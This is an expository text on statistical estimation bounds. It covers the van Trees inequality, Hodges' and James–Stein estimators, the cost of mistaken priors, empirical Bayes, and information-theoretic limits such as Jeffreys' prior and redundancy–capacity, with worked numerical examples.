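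Suppose someone draws θ from the prior and generates data using θ, but writes down θ − s instead of θ, where s is a small unknown shift. The shift doesn't change the data, so it doesn't change any guess based on them. The guess minus the written value therefore rises by s. After subtracting a constant, this difference is an unbiased estimator of s, even if the guess is a biased estimate of θ. The Fisher information about s, in the data and the written value together, is the average Fisher information about θ plus J(π). Applying the Cramér–Rao bound to s gives the van Trees inequality.

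This derivation proves slightly more than the van Trees bound. The Cramér–Rao bound limits the variance of the difference between guess and truth, and the mean squared error is that variance plus the square of the average difference. Any rule's mean squared error is therefore at least the van Trees bound plus the square of its average bias. For one weighing on the crude scale, where the floor is 20, a rule whose guesses average 2 kg too high across the population has a mean squared error of at least 24.

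### The best prior on an interval

For a bound on worst-case risk we can choose any prior, and if the Fisher information is the same everywhere, the best choice is the prior with the smallest J. On the interval from −1 to 1, this is

π(t) = cos²(πt/2), with J = π²

(on the right, π is the number). If we write the density as the square of a function, finding the smallest J is the same problem as finding the slowest vibration of a string fixed at both ends, which is half a wave. Therefore

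minimax risk ≥ 1 / ( I + π² ).

The smallest J for a prior on the interval from −m to m is π²/m². For one reading with noise variance 1, the bound is then 1/(1 + π²/m²). When m is large, this is about 1 − π²/m², which matches Bickel's formula for the minimax risk, so the bound is nearly tight. When m = 1, the bound is only 0.09, while the minimax risk is 0.45.

A narrow version of this prior shows that, in large samples, the Cramér–Rao bound limits biased estimators too. With 10,000 flips and the prior spread over θ between 0.4 and 0.6, the prior information J is 987, small compared with the average Fisher information of about 40,200. The resulting bound is 0.0000243, just below the minimax risk of 0.0000245. As n grows, we can shrink the interval slowly enough that J remains negligible. The worst-case risk near any value θ₀ is then at least about 1/(nI(θ₀)), where I(θ₀) is the information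 in one observation. An estimator may do better at θ₀ itself, but not throughout the neighborhood. Gill and Levit used this argument to give a short proof of a large-sample limit that had previously required the much more elaborate theory of Jaroslav Hájek and Le Cam.

Researchers still use the cosine-squared prior. *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy From Weak Pairwise Judgments* (2026) applies it to semantic entropy, a measure of how much a set of answers varies in meaning, when the only data are unreliable judgments about pairs of answers.

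### Priors with weight at the edges

The inequality requires the prior to vanish at the ends, which rules out some important cases. A uniform prior jumps from zero to a positive density there, so its prior information is infinite and the inequality gives a bound of zero, as it does for the ten-flip coin with a uniform prior. The condition also excludes the least favorable priors for a mean in a short interval, which put all their weight on the two ends.

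Aras and colleagues solve part of the problem for log-concave priors, whose log density is concave, such as the normal and uniform distributions. They prove that if the prior variance is at least the reciprocal of the average Fisher information, the floor is at least a fixed fraction of that reciprocal. This bound does not involve J.

Young (2026), in *The augmented van Trees inequality*, removes the condition by introducing an auxiliary function a(θ) that vanishes at the ends, so the prior doesn't have to. The result is

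Bayes risk ≥ ( ∫ a dθ )² / ∫ [ ( I a² + a′² ) / π ] dθ.

The proof is the same as before, except that it starts from the derivative of p(x|θ)a(θ). Choosing a = π gives the classical inequality, and another choice can give a higher bound. In one dimension, a weighted inequality in Gill and Levit's paper already has this form, but it still requires a prior that vanishes at the ends.

For n flips of a coin from the uniform machine, let a(θ) = θ(1 − θ). The integral of a is 1/6, and the denominator is n/6 + 1/3. The bound is

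(1/36) / ( (n + 2)/6 ) = 1 / ( 6(n + 2) ),

which is exactly the Bayes risk, 1/72 for ten flips. Young's theorem assumes that the integral of the Fisher information is finite, which isn't true for a coin, but the proof still works in this case. The Cauchy–Schwarz step loses nothing, because differentiating θ^(X + 1)(1 − θ)^(11 − X) and dividing by θ^X(1 − θ)^(10 − X) gives (X + 1) − 12θ. This is 12 times the error of the posterior mean.

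For a worst-case bound on the interval from −1 to 1, we can choose both a and the prior. Young takes an a that equals 1 over most of the interval and drops steeply to zero at the ends. The best prior for this a puts a fraction 1/(√I + 1) of its weight very close to the ends and spreads the rest evenly. As the drop becomes steeper, the bound approaches

1 / (√I + 1)².

Another choice is the triangle a(t) = 1 − |t|. The table compares the bounds with 1/(I + 1), the worst-case risk of the best rule that multiplies a normal reading by a constant.

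| Fisher information I | Classical, 1/(I + π²) | Steep-edged a, 1/(√I + 1)² | Triangular a | Best linear rule, normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.101 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.092 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.053 | 0.0625 | 0.070 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0083 | 0.0093 | 0.0099 |

With no data, the steep-edged bound is exact, since the opponent can put all the weight at the two ends and the best guess is 0. But it falls below the classical bound when I is above about 19.7, because its denominator exceeds I by 2√I + 1, which grows with I, while the classical denominator always exceeds I by π². Both are valid lower bounds on the same risk, so it makes sense to calculate both and use the larger. Young also gives a sharper bound based on powers of the triangle, choosing the best power for each I.

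None of these bounds is tight at I = 9. For normal noise, the best linear rule's worst-case risk is at most 25 percent above the minimax risk, so the minimax risk is at least 0.08.

### Curves

The same method works when the unknown is a whole curve. We choose a family of curves that depends on a single number t and apply the inequality to t. Anyone who can estimate every possible curve accurately can also estimate the curves in this family.

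Gill and Levit consider experiments in which a researcher examines each of n animals once, at a random time, and sees only whether it has a tumor yet. The researcher wants to estimate the fraction of animals that have a tumor by a particular time. To get a lower bound on the error, Gill and Levit take the curve of this fraction over time and add a bump of width h around that time, with an unknown height of at most a constant multiple of h. Only animals examined within the bump's width provide information about its height, so the Fisher information is proportional to nh. The prior information is proportional to 1/h². Setting h = n^(−1/3) makes both proportional to n^(2/3), so the worst-case squared error cannot fall faster than n^(−2/3).

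Young applies the augmented inequality to the regression problem of estimating the height of a smooth curve at one point from n noisy observations. The curve's slope can change only at a limited rate, so a bump of width h can reach a height of order h², and the worst-case squared error falls as n^(−4/5). In large samples, Young's lower bound is within a factor of 1.37 of the worst-case error of a simple local average, so no other estimator can reduce that error by more than about 27 percent.

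For every smoothness level and dimension Young considers, the factor is at most 1.69. Young also proves that, as the number of dimensions grows and the sample grows fast enough, the local average attains the minimax risk exactly. The classical inequality would leave a gap of π², or nearly tenfold. In high dimensions, the bumps that give the best bound carry very little information about their own height. The same is true in the first row of the table, where the classical bound is too low by the same factor.

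### Several unknowns

If θ has several coordinates, Fisher information becomes a matrix, and so does the information in the prior. The total squared error is at least the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

( average Fisher information matrix + prior information matrix )⁻¹.

Suppose there are two unknowns, each with prior information 1, and the data have Fisher information 99 about the first and none about the second. The bound is 1/100 + 1, or 1.01, nearly all of it from the second unknown. A simpler inequality in Gill and Levit's paper uses only the total information, so it gives 4/101, or about 0.04, both in this case and when the same information is split equally between the two unknowns.

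*Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding* (2026) uses the matrix form to study privacy. A person's data are the parameter, and an attacker sees only a noisy encoding of them. The inequality limits how accurately any attacker can reconstruct the data, but it requires a prior over the data.

### Other losses and rough models

The classical inequality applies to squared error. Young extends the augmented version to any power of the absolute error greater than one. Aras and colleagues draw attention to a stronger inequality, which Efroimovich proved in 1979 but which remained little known outside the Russian literature. It uses the same two kinds of information to bound the uncertainty left in the posterior, so it is useful for other losses too.

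The inequality also covers a smooth function ψ(θ) of the parameter if we replace the 1 in the numerator with the square of the average slope of ψ. Gill and Levit use this to study the square root of a normal mean that may be arbitrarily close to zero. The square root is very steep there, and they prove that the worst-case squared error cannot fall faster than n^(−1/2).

A function with a kink, such as the larger of θ and 0, has no slope at the kink, so Takatsu and Kuchibhotla (2024), in *Generalized van Trees inequality*, replace it with a smooth approximation. They take the square root of the van Trees bound for the approximation, subtract the root mean squared distance between the approximation and the true function, and square the result if it is positive. A closer approximation reduces the distance but may also lower the van Trees bound, so the best choice balances the two effects.

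The model must also change smoothly with θ. In the bus example, each possible wait from 0 to θ minutes has density 1/θ, so the score is always −1/θ and doesn't average to zero as the proof requires. Using the formula anyway would give an information of n/θ². For a bus that runs every 10 minutes, an unbiased estimate from 100 waits would then need a variance of at least 1 square minute. But multiplying the longest wait by 101/100 gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of 0.0098 square minutes.

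For such models, Takatsu and Kuchibhotla shift θ by a finite amount instead of taking a derivative. They measure the resulting change with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two distributions' probabilities and is always finite. For the bus, a shift proportional to 1/n keeps this distance small enough to give a useful bound, which falls at the correct rate of 1/n².

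## Does the floor bind a learner whose prior is wrong?

If θ really varies according to a distribution π, the Bayes risk r(π) is a floor on the average error of every learner, even one who assumes a different distribution, because the proof covered all rules for turning data into guesses. A learner with the wrong prior may do far worse than the floor, and may also miscalculate it. The floor applies only to error averaged over π, so a learner can still do better than r(π) at some values of θ.

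### Hodges' estimator

A rule that always guesses θ₀ has no error when the true parameter is θ₀. Harold Hotelling raised this point in a 1930 letter to Ronald Fisher, who believed that no estimator could have a large-sample variance below the Cramér–Rao bound. A constant guess is useless for any other parameter value, but Joseph Hodges found a stronger counterexample in 1951.

Suppose we take n readings of an unknown mean θ, each with normal noise of variance 1. The sample mean has a squared error of 1/n at every θ, which equals the Cramér–Rao bound. One version of Hodges' rule estimates θ by the sample mean, or by half the sample mean if that mean is within n^(−1/4) of zero. If θ is zero, the sample mean is nearly always inside this cutoff, so the rule's squared error is about 1/(4n). If θ is any other number, the cutoff eventually shrinks below |θ| as n grows, and the rule then almost always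 uses the full sample mean. Statisticians call such a rule superefficient because, in the limit, it has a quarter of the sample mean's error at zero and the same error everywhere else.

For any finite n, however, Hodges' rule does badly at some values of θ near zero. Vos (2026) calculates its exact error in *On the Role of Fisher Information, Variance and Asymptotics in Statistical Inference*. For the sample mean, n times the mean squared error is always 1. For Hodges' rule, it rises to 2.5 with 100 readings and to 6.0 with 1,000. With a million readings, it exceeds 200 when θ is 0.029, because the sample mean is then just inside the cutoff of 0.032 and the rule halves it.

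Lucien Le Cam announced in 1952 that the values of θ where an estimator is superefficient have measure zero (total length zero). *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability* (Vovk, 2008) recounts that the proof in Le Cam's dissertation was wrong, and that Le Cam and Raghu Bahadur later gave correct ones. These proofs assume that the estimator's error, multiplied by √n, approaches a normal distribution. Vovk drops that assumption and proves that a computable estimator is superefficient only at computable numbers, of which there are only countably many.

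Any prior with a density gives these values probability zero, so superefficiency can't lower the average error over such a prior. Hodges' rule raises it. If θ has a standard normal prior, the rule's average error with a million readings is about 3.1/n, while the floor is almost exactly 1/n.

### A prior in a small neighborhood

Even a prior confined to a tiny interval around zero reveals the cost. Let θ lie within c/√n of zero, with the cosine-squared prior from the previous section. By the van Trees inequality, the average error of any rule is then at least

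1 / ( n(1 + π²/c²) ).

For c = 10, the floor is 0.91/n. With a million readings, the interval runs from −0.01 to 0.01, and when θ lies in it, Hodges' rule halves almost every sample mean. The rule's error is then (1 + nθ²)/(4n), with the first term due to noise and the second to bias. This is smaller than the sample mean's error only when θ is within 0.0017 of zero, and the rule's average error over the interval is 3.5/n.

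Gassiat and Stoltz use priors that shrink at this rate to prove a version of Jaroslav Hájek's 1972 theorem. The theorem shows that the local worst-case limit from the previous section, 1/(nI(θ₀)), already applies within c/√n of θ₀ when n and c are both large. Superefficiency at θ₀ therefore can't extend even a moderate number of standard errors to either side.

Judging an estimator by its worst error in a neighborhood makes sense when we have no reason to single out one value. Vovk thinks it less convincing when we do. For instance, the difference θ between two treatments could be exactly zero. A prior with half its weight on zero and the rest spread smoothly has a floor of about 0.5/n in large samples, because the data will nearly always show whether θ is zero. Someone with good grounds for that prior can reasonably expect to beat the Cramér–Rao bound on average.

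### The James–Stein estimator

Hodges' rule does better than the sample mean at some values of the true mean and worse at others. With three or more means to estimate, another rule does better than the sample mean whatever the true means are.

Suppose θ has d coordinates, we have one reading of each with normal noise of variance 1, and the loss is the total squared error. The raw readings have a risk of d at every θ, which is also the minimax risk. Charles Stein proved in 1956 that some rule beats them everywhere if d is at least 3, and in 1961 Willard James and Stein published one:

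( 1 − (d − 2)/S ) X, where S = X₁² + … + X_d².

This rule moves all the readings toward zero, by a larger fraction when S is small.

To find its risk, consider a rule that subtracts aX/S from X for some constant a. Expanding the square gives

risk = d − 2a E[ Σ (Xᵢ − θᵢ)Xᵢ/S ] + a² E[1/S].

For normal noise, integration by parts shows that the average of (Xᵢ − θᵢ)g(X) equals the average slope of g in direction i. The slopes of Xᵢ/S add up to (d − 2)/S, so

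risk = d − [ 2a(d − 2) − a² ] E[1/S].

The best choice is a = d − 2, which gives a risk of d − (d − 2)²E[1/S]. This is below d at every θ. With one or two coordinates the argument fails, and no rule beats the raw readings at every θ.

For ten means, the James–Stein estimator's risk is 2 if they are all 0, 6.2 if they are all 1, and 9.94 if they are all 10. The raw readings have a risk of 10 in each case. As the means move away from zero, the James–Stein risk approaches 10, so its worst-case risk is 10. The estimator therefore doesn't break the minimax floor, which rules out only a worst-case risk below 10.

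The James–Stein estimator's average error also stays above every Bayes floor. If the means come from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance A, the floor is dA/(A + 1). Under this prior the average of 1/S is 1/((d − 2)(A + 1)), so the estimator's average error is exactly 2/(A + 1) above the floor.

The rule lowers the total risk, but it can raise the risk for an individual mean. Suppose nine of the ten means are 0 and the tenth is 4. The total risk falls from 10 to 7.2, but the risk for the tenth mean rises from 1 to 2.9, because the rule moves its reading toward zero along with the others.

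The James–Stein estimator can also be improved. When S is less than d − 2, the multiplier is negative and the rule reverses the sign of every reading. For ten means that are all zero, this happens 37 percent of the time. Replacing negative multipliers with zero lowers the risk at every θ. *Improving the James-Stein estimator via q-number shrinkage* (2026) proposes another rule that has lower risk than James–Stein at every θ and needs no tuning.

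### The cost of a mistaken prior

Suppose θ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, but a learner assumes a variance of 0.25. There is one reading with noise variance 1. The best rule multiplies the reading by 4/5 and has an average error of 0.8. The learner multiplies it by 1/5 instead, and reports a posterior variance of 0.2. The learner's actual average error is

(1/5)² × 1 + (4/5)² × 4 = 2.6.

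The first term comes from the noise and the second from shrinking θ too much. A learner who ignored the prior and used the raw reading would have an average error of 1.

The learner's error exceeds the floor by 1.8, which is the mean squared distance between the learner's guess and the correct posterior mean. Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, calls this excess the regret. The learner's reported error of 0.2 is below the floor of 0.8 only because the learner calculated it from the wrong prior.

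| Readings | Floor | Error the learner reports | Learner's actual average error | Average error of the sample mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.60 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.098 | 0.071 | 0.378 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.00998 | 0.00962 | 0.0152 | 0.01 |

With ten readings, the actual error is still more than five times the reported one. With a hundred it is 58 percent higher.

A prior doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. With one reading, a learner who assumes a variance of s does better than the raw reading as long as the true variance is below 2s + 1. For s = 0.25, the limit is 1.5, or six times the assumed variance. Assuming too large a variance is safer than assuming too small a one. If the learner assumes 4 and the truth is 0.25, the average error is 0.65, which is well above the floor of 0.2 but still lower than the raw reading's error.

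### A bound on the cost under log loss

Under log loss, the total extra loss from a wrong prior has a limit that doesn't depend on the amount of data. Before each observation, the learner gives every possible outcome a probability, and it loses −log q if the outcome that occurs had probability q. The probabilities of successive observations multiply to give Q(x), the learner's probability for the whole sequence x, so its total loss is −log Q(x).

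Let π be the true prior and ρ the one the learner assumes. A forecaster who used π would give the sequence its true average probability P(x), and nobody can have a lower expected total loss. The expected extra loss from using ρ is therefore

E[ log( P(X)/Q(X) ) ] = D(P‖Q).

Now consider the parameter and the data together. The pair (θ, x) has probability π(θ)p(x|θ) under the true prior and ρ(θ)p(x|θ) under the assumed one. The ratio is π(θ)/ρ(θ), because the learner has the right model, so the KL divergence between the two joint distributions is D(π‖ρ). Discarding θ and keeping only the data can't increase a divergence. Hence

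total extra loss ≤ D(π‖ρ).

For the normal priors with variances 4 and 0.25, the limit is 6.1 nats. The cumulative extra loss is 0.8 nats after one observation, 4.1 after ten and 5.8 after a hundred, so most of it comes early. The gap between the limit and the extra loss so far is the average divergence between the correct posterior and the learner's posterior.

A similar limit holds when one fixed θ is true and the learner gives it a prior probability of one in a million. The learner then loses at most 20 bits in total compared with someone who knows θ, however long the sequence is.

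### When the prior excludes the truth

If the learner gives zero probability to values of θ that can occur, D(π‖ρ) is infinite and the bound is uninformative. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, study this case by choosing a stand-in for the true θ from the values the learner allows. They bound the learner's average error per observation by the sum of the error that remains even with the stand-in, the error from having to learn it, and a KL term divided by the number of observations. With more data, the second and third terms can shrink to zero, but the first may not.

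In one of their examples, an outcome depends on d inputs plus noise of variance σ². The inputs are independent and have variance 1, and their coefficients come from a prior with variance 1/d. The learner assumes that the last coefficient is zero. More data will reveal the other coefficients, but the learner's extra log loss per prediction, compared with someone who knows all of them, settles at an average of

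1/(2dσ²).

With ten inputs and a noise variance of 0.01, the extra loss is 5 nats. The learner mistakes variation from the ignored input for noise, but its forecasts allow for far too little noise. If the learner instead assumes a noise variance of 0.11, which is also false but covers the average effect of the missing input, the extra loss settles at ½ log(1 + 1/(dσ²)), or 1.2 nats, about three quarters less.

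Excluding possibilities can be worthwhile when computing power is scarce. Jeon and Van Roy analyze a small neural network that learns from data generated by an infinitely wide one. A larger network can approximate the infinitely wide one more closely, but a fixed computing budget then allows fewer training examples. Their error bound is lowest when the numbers of parameters and examples both grow roughly as the square root of the budget.

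### Guarding against a set of priors

A learner who isn't sure of the prior can specify a set of plausible priors, Γ, and choose the rule with the smallest worst-case average error over that set. This approach is called Γ-minimax, and Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good proposed versions of it in the early 1950s. It gives the Bayes rule when Γ contains a single prior and the ordinary minimax rule when Γ contains every prior.

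Suppose the learner knows only that the prior is centered on zero and has a variance between 0.25 and 4. A rule that multiplies the reading by b has an average error of b² + (1 − b)²v when the variance is v. This error is highest at v = 4, so the learner should use b = 0.8, which minimizes it there and keeps the average error at or below 0.8 across the whole range. This holds for any prior shape, since the average error of a multiplying rule depends only on the variance. No rule can guarantee a lower average error, because 0.8 is the floor for the normal prior with variance 4.

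This choice leaves the learner's error well above the floor if the variance turns out to be 0.25. The learner can instead minimize its largest regret, the most its error can exceed the floor. Among rules that multiply the reading by a constant b, this gives b = 0.6, with an error at most 0.2 above the floor for any variance in the range.

| Multiplier b | Average error if the variance is 0.25 | Average error if the variance is 4 |
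|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (assumes 0.25) | 0.20 | 2.60 |
| 0.6 (smallest maximum regret) | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 (Γ-minimax) | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 1 (raw reading) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The learner still has to choose Γ. A very large set makes the resulting rule nearly as pessimistic as the minimax rule, but a small one may exclude the true prior.

With five or more means, a learner can also choose a prior whose rule never has higher risk than the raw readings. The mistaken learner's rule removed 80 percent of a reading however large it was, so its risk grew without limit as θ moved away from zero. A safer rule removes a smaller fraction when the readings are far from the learner's initial guess. In the notation of the James–Stein section, a rule that subtracts r(S)X/S from the readings has risk at most d at every θ if r never decreases as S grows and stays between 0 and 2(d − 2). Some proper priors give rules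 that meet these conditions when d is at least 5.

*Proper Bayes minimax multiple shrinkage estimation* (Bhagwat, Strawderman and George, 2026) extends this protection to a learner with several competing guesses about θ. The prior is a mixture with one component around each guess, and the posterior gives more weight to the components that fit the readings better. The paper is the first to show that a proper prior of this kind can give a risk of at most d at every θ. In simulations, the improvement near each guess was almost as large as if the learner had used that guess alone.

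### Estimating the prior from many problems

A learner can also estimate the prior from data on similar problems, as in the two-clinic example with Robbins's formula. This approach is called empirical Bayes. The James–Stein estimator is an example, as Efron (2023) explains in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*. If the means come from a normal prior with variance A, the best multiplier is 1 − 1/(A + 1). The learner doesn't know A, but (d − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(A + 1), and substituting it gives the James–Stein rule.

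This also explains the excess of 2/(A + 1), which comes from having to estimate the prior. The total excess doesn't grow with the number of problems, so the excess per problem falls as problems are added. When A is 4, the floor is 0.8 per problem. The James–Stein estimator's average error is 0.84 with ten problems and 0.804 with a hundred. A learner who estimates the variance from ten problems therefore comes much closer to the floor than the one who wrongly assumed it was 0.25.

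The prior doesn't have to be normal. An example in Efron's 2019 paper has 1,500 means, with 500 between −1.7 and −0.7 and 1,000 between 0.7 and 2.7. Each mean has one reading, with noise variance 1. The raw readings have an average error of 1. A learner who knew the list of true means, but not which reading belongs to which mean, could use the list as a prior and reduce the error to 0.563. Estimating the prior from the readings alone gives 0.571. Even with only 150 means, the error is about 0.64.

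A poorly chosen family of priors can hide the most interesting cases. Efron (2023) examines 6,033 genes, each with a score for how differently it behaves in men with prostate cancer and in healthy men. The James–Stein rule multiplies every score by 0.224, so a score of 4 becomes 0.90. A more flexible estimate of the prior gives 2.56 for the same score. Most genes appear to have no effect and a few have large ones, and a single normal curve can't describe both groups well.

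### Three views of what the floor means

In the example of the mistaken prior, three numbers could be called the floor for one reading: the 0.2 that the learner calculates, the floor of 0.8 for the population from which θ comes, and the minimax risk of 1. Statisticians disagree about which kind of number matters.

For a subjective Bayesian, the learner's 0.2 is legitimate because it follows from the learner's beliefs. Jeon and Van Roy cite Leonard Savage's result that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality acts as if they had subjective probabilities. On this view, someone who has to make a decision in effect already has a prior, and may as well state it. Jeon and Van Roy also object to error bounds that must hold for every possible data distribution. Suppose a label depends on one of many inputs in one problem and on all of them in another. The first problem should be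 easier to learn, but standard worst-case bounds are the same for both.

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) adds that, under standard conditions, Bayes rules are admissible, meaning that no other rule is at least as good at every θ and better at some. But the mistaken learner's rule is admissible too, and its average error is 2.6. The main objection to the subjective view is that consistent beliefs can still be badly wrong, and a floor calculated from them may then be far below the actual error.

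A frequentist can use the prior only as a device for deriving the minimax risk of 1. The argument for this is that people with different beliefs must all accept the conclusion. Even an admirer of Hodges' rule who is convinced that θ is zero can't deny that the rule's error is large near zero. But deciding which values of θ to take seriously requires some of the same judgment as choosing a prior. If zero is a special value, as when comparing two treatments, the improvement at zero may matter more than a large error nearby.

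An empirical Bayesian treats the floor, 0.8 in the example, as a fact about a population. With enough similar problems, they can estimate that number and check it against data. Efron's oracle example doesn't require the means to be random, since its prior is a list of the true values. Anyone who cares about the total error over those 1,500 problems, Bayesian or not, has reason to use that prior.

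The main objection is that the problems may not belong together, a point Neyman raised about the two lots of shoes. Efron imagines that one group of means in the oracle example concerns traffic accidents and the other flood damage. An insurer planning next year's rates may be happy to reduce the total error across both, but someone assessing a single flood claim has little reason to let traffic accidents influence the estimate. The tenth mean in the James–Stein example has the same problem, since combining it with the other nine nearly tripled its error. A narrower population may be more relevant, but it leaves fewer cases for estimating the prior.

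## How much information can finite data carry about a parameter?

Under log loss, using the wrong prior instead of the right one adds a limited amount to a learner's total loss. Even a learner with the right prior has a higher total loss than someone who knows θ, and the average difference is exactly the mutual information between θ and the data. This mutual information also limits how accurately anyone can estimate θ.

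### Log loss and mutual information

If a forecast gives probability q to the outcome that occurs, its log loss is −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit when q is 1/2 and 2 bits when q is 1/4. Forecasters minimize their expected loss by stating the probabilities they believe. In data compression, log loss is about the number of bits that an ideal code based on the forecast needs to store the outcome.

Suppose a forecaster gives probability Q(x) to a sequence x of n observations. Someone who knows θ would give it P_θ(x), so the forecaster's expected excess loss is D(P_θ‖Q). Let P̄ again be the distribution of the data after averaging over the prior. Then

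log [ P_θ(x)/Q(x) ] = log [ P_θ(x)/P̄(x) ] + log [ P̄(x)/Q(x) ],

and averaging over θ and x gives

average excess loss = I(θ; X) + D(P̄‖Q).

The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when Q is P̄. The best forecaster therefore uses P̄, which means updating the prior by Bayes' rule after each observation. Its total excess log loss over n forecasts is I(θ; X) on average, so mutual information is the Bayes risk for that loss.

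Jeon and Van Roy interpret this to mean that a forecaster can gain a nat of information about θ only by losing a nat on some prediction. The total loss is limited if θ has finitely many possible values. With the two coins in the drawer, there is only one bit to learn, so on average the best forecaster never loses more than one bit in total compared with someone who knows which coin it is. The first flip accounts for 0.19 of that bit.

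For a coin from the uniform machine, the total information about θ grows slowly but without limit as the number of flips increases. Before the first flip, the best forecast is 1/2, with a loss of 1 bit. Someone who knows the bias θ has an average loss of 0.72 bits, so one flip carries 0.28 bits of information about θ. A hundred flips carry 2.74 bits. Recording those flips with an ideal code takes about 75 bits on average, and 72 of them describe randomness that even someone who knew θ could not predict.

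### The worst case

The best forecaster for a given prior may do badly at some values of θ. As with other losses, the Bayes risk of any prior is a lower bound on the worst-case excess. The redundancy–capacity theorem states that the largest of these lower bounds is exact:

min over Q of [ max over θ of D(P_θ‖Q) ] = max over π of I(θ; X).

"Redundancy" is the extra length of a compressed file that results from designing the code without knowing θ. "Capacity" comes from the study of communication. If θ is a message and X is the noisy signal received, the right side is the most information the channel can carry. Lafferty and Wasserman (2001), in *Iterative Markov Chain Monte Carlo Computation of Reference Priors and Minimax Risk*, credit David Haussler with the first fully general proof, in 1997.

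For one coin flip, both sides equal 1 bit. On the left side, a forecast of 1/2 has an excess loss of at most 1 bit, reached when the coin has two heads or two tails. Any other forecast has a larger excess loss on one of those two coins. On the right side, the best prior gives each of them probability 1/2, so a single flip shows which one it is.

Under that prior, the minimum squared error in estimating θ is zero after one flip. A prior that maximizes information therefore doesn't have to make θ hard to estimate. The forecaster loses one bit because the forecast is made before the flip, while θ is estimated after it.

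### How information grows

Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron worked out how the information grows in smooth models with d parameters. Krattenthaler and Slater, in *Asymptotic Redundancies for Universal Quantum Coding*, summarize the result. For large n, the excess loss at θ of a forecaster with prior π is approximately

(d/2) log( n/2πe ) + ½ log F(θ) − log π(θ),

where the π in 2πe is the number and F(θ) is the Fisher information in one observation, or the determinant of the Fisher information matrix if there are several parameters. Averaging over the prior gives the mutual information.

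With one parameter, the formula follows from the shape of the posterior, which for large n is roughly normal with variance 1/(nF(θ)). The differential entropy of a density p, −∫ p log p, measures how spread out it is. For a normal distribution with variance v it is ½ log(2πev). Mutual information is the entropy of the prior minus the average entropy of the posterior, so

I(θ; X) ≈ ½ log( n/2πe ) + ∫ π(θ) [ ½ log F(θ) − log π(θ) ] dθ.

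Quadrupling the data halves the width of the posterior and adds one bit of information about θ, roughly one more binary digit. With d parameters, it adds d bits.

For the uniform coin, the integral is exactly 1 nat. The approximation is useless for one flip but very good for a hundred.

| Flips n | Exact information, in bits | Clarke–Barron approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | −0.60 |
| 10 | 1.23 | 1.06 |
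| 100 | 2.74 | 2.72 |
| 10,000 | 6.04 | 6.04 |

### Jeffreys' prior

To find the prior that maximizes information for large n, we only need to consider the integral, since the first term doesn't depend on the prior. Let c be the integral of √F(θ) over the parameter's range, and let π_J be the density √F(θ)/c. The integral in the formula then equals

log c − D(π‖π_J),

which is largest when π is π_J. Harold Jeffreys had proposed this prior in 1946 for a different reason. It gives the same answers whether we describe a coin by its probability of heads, its odds or any other smooth function of θ. A uniform prior doesn't have this property, because it is no longer uniform after such a change. According to Krattenthaler and Slater, I. J. Good complained in a review that Clarke and Barron had presumably overlooked Good's own earlier work, which had also identified Jeffreys' prior as least favorable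 under this kind of loss.

For a coin, Jeffreys' prior is Beta(1/2, 1/2), which gives more weight to very biased coins than the uniform prior does. In large samples, the flips carry 0.21 bits more information under Jeffreys' prior than under the uniform one. A hundred flips carry about 3.0 bits under Jeffreys' prior and 2.74 under the uniform. With π_J as the prior, Clarke and Barron's formula gives the same excess loss at every θ, as expected of a minimax forecaster, but the formula holds only when θ is away from 0 and 1. The next table gives the excess loss in bits over a hundred flips.

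| Forecaster's prior | Fair coin | Two-headed coin | Average over the uniform machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.29 | 6.66 | 2.74 |
| Jeffreys | 2.93 | 4.15 | 2.93 |

The forecaster with Jeffreys' prior still loses 1.22 bits more on a two-headed coin than on a fair one, and this gap doesn't shrink as n grows. *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (Yagli, Altuğ and Verdú, 2017) describes a remedy by Qun Xie and Barron, who put extra weight near the edges of the parameter's range. This attains the minimax value for coins and dice in large samples. For a six-sided die rolled 600 times, the minimax excess is about 17 bits. Recording 600 rolls of a fair die takes about 1,551 bits, so not knowing the die's probabilities adds about 1 percent.

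A forecaster may want a guarantee that holds for every sequence, not only on average. If we measure the excess against the θ that best fits the rolls in hindsight, the best such guarantee is worse than the average one by only half a nat per free parameter, or 3.6 bits in total for the die.

### The most informative prior is usually a list of points

Jeffreys' prior maximizes information only in the limit of unlimited data. Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2018) point out in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* that real data are always finite. For a finite amount of data, the prior that maximizes information almost always puts all its weight on a finite number of parameter values.

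The reason is the same as for the least favorable prior of a bounded normal mean, with the divergence D(P_θ‖P̄) in place of the risk. The divergence must reach its maximum at every point with positive weight, and unless it is constant, it reaches it at only finitely many points. An exact symmetry can make it constant. For example, if θ is a position on a circle and the noise is the same everywhere, the best prior is uniform.

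For one flip, the prior that maximizes the information is split between a two-headed and a two-tailed coin. For two flips, we can solve for the best prior by hand. It gives each of those coins probability 15/34 and a fair coin probability 2/17. Two flips then carry log₂(17/8), or 1.09 bits, compared with 0.48 bits under the uniform prior. A forecaster who uses the best prior gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first flip and, if it lands heads, 16/17 on the second. These forecasts limit the expected excess loss over the two flips to 1.09 bits for every coin. A forecaster with the uniform prior would give heads a probability of 2/3 on the second flip after a first head, and would lose 1.58 bits over both flips of a two-headed coin.

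Larger problems require a computer. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts with positive weights on a grid of values of θ, multiplies each weight by e^D, where D is that point's divergence in nats from the current P̄, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. Repeating these steps raises the information to its maximum. Mattingly and colleagues find that the weights concentrate on five points when the data are a single normal reading whose mean lies in an interval ten standard deviations wide. Lafferty and Wasserman replace the sums over θ with random samples, so the method also works when there are too many parameters for a grid.

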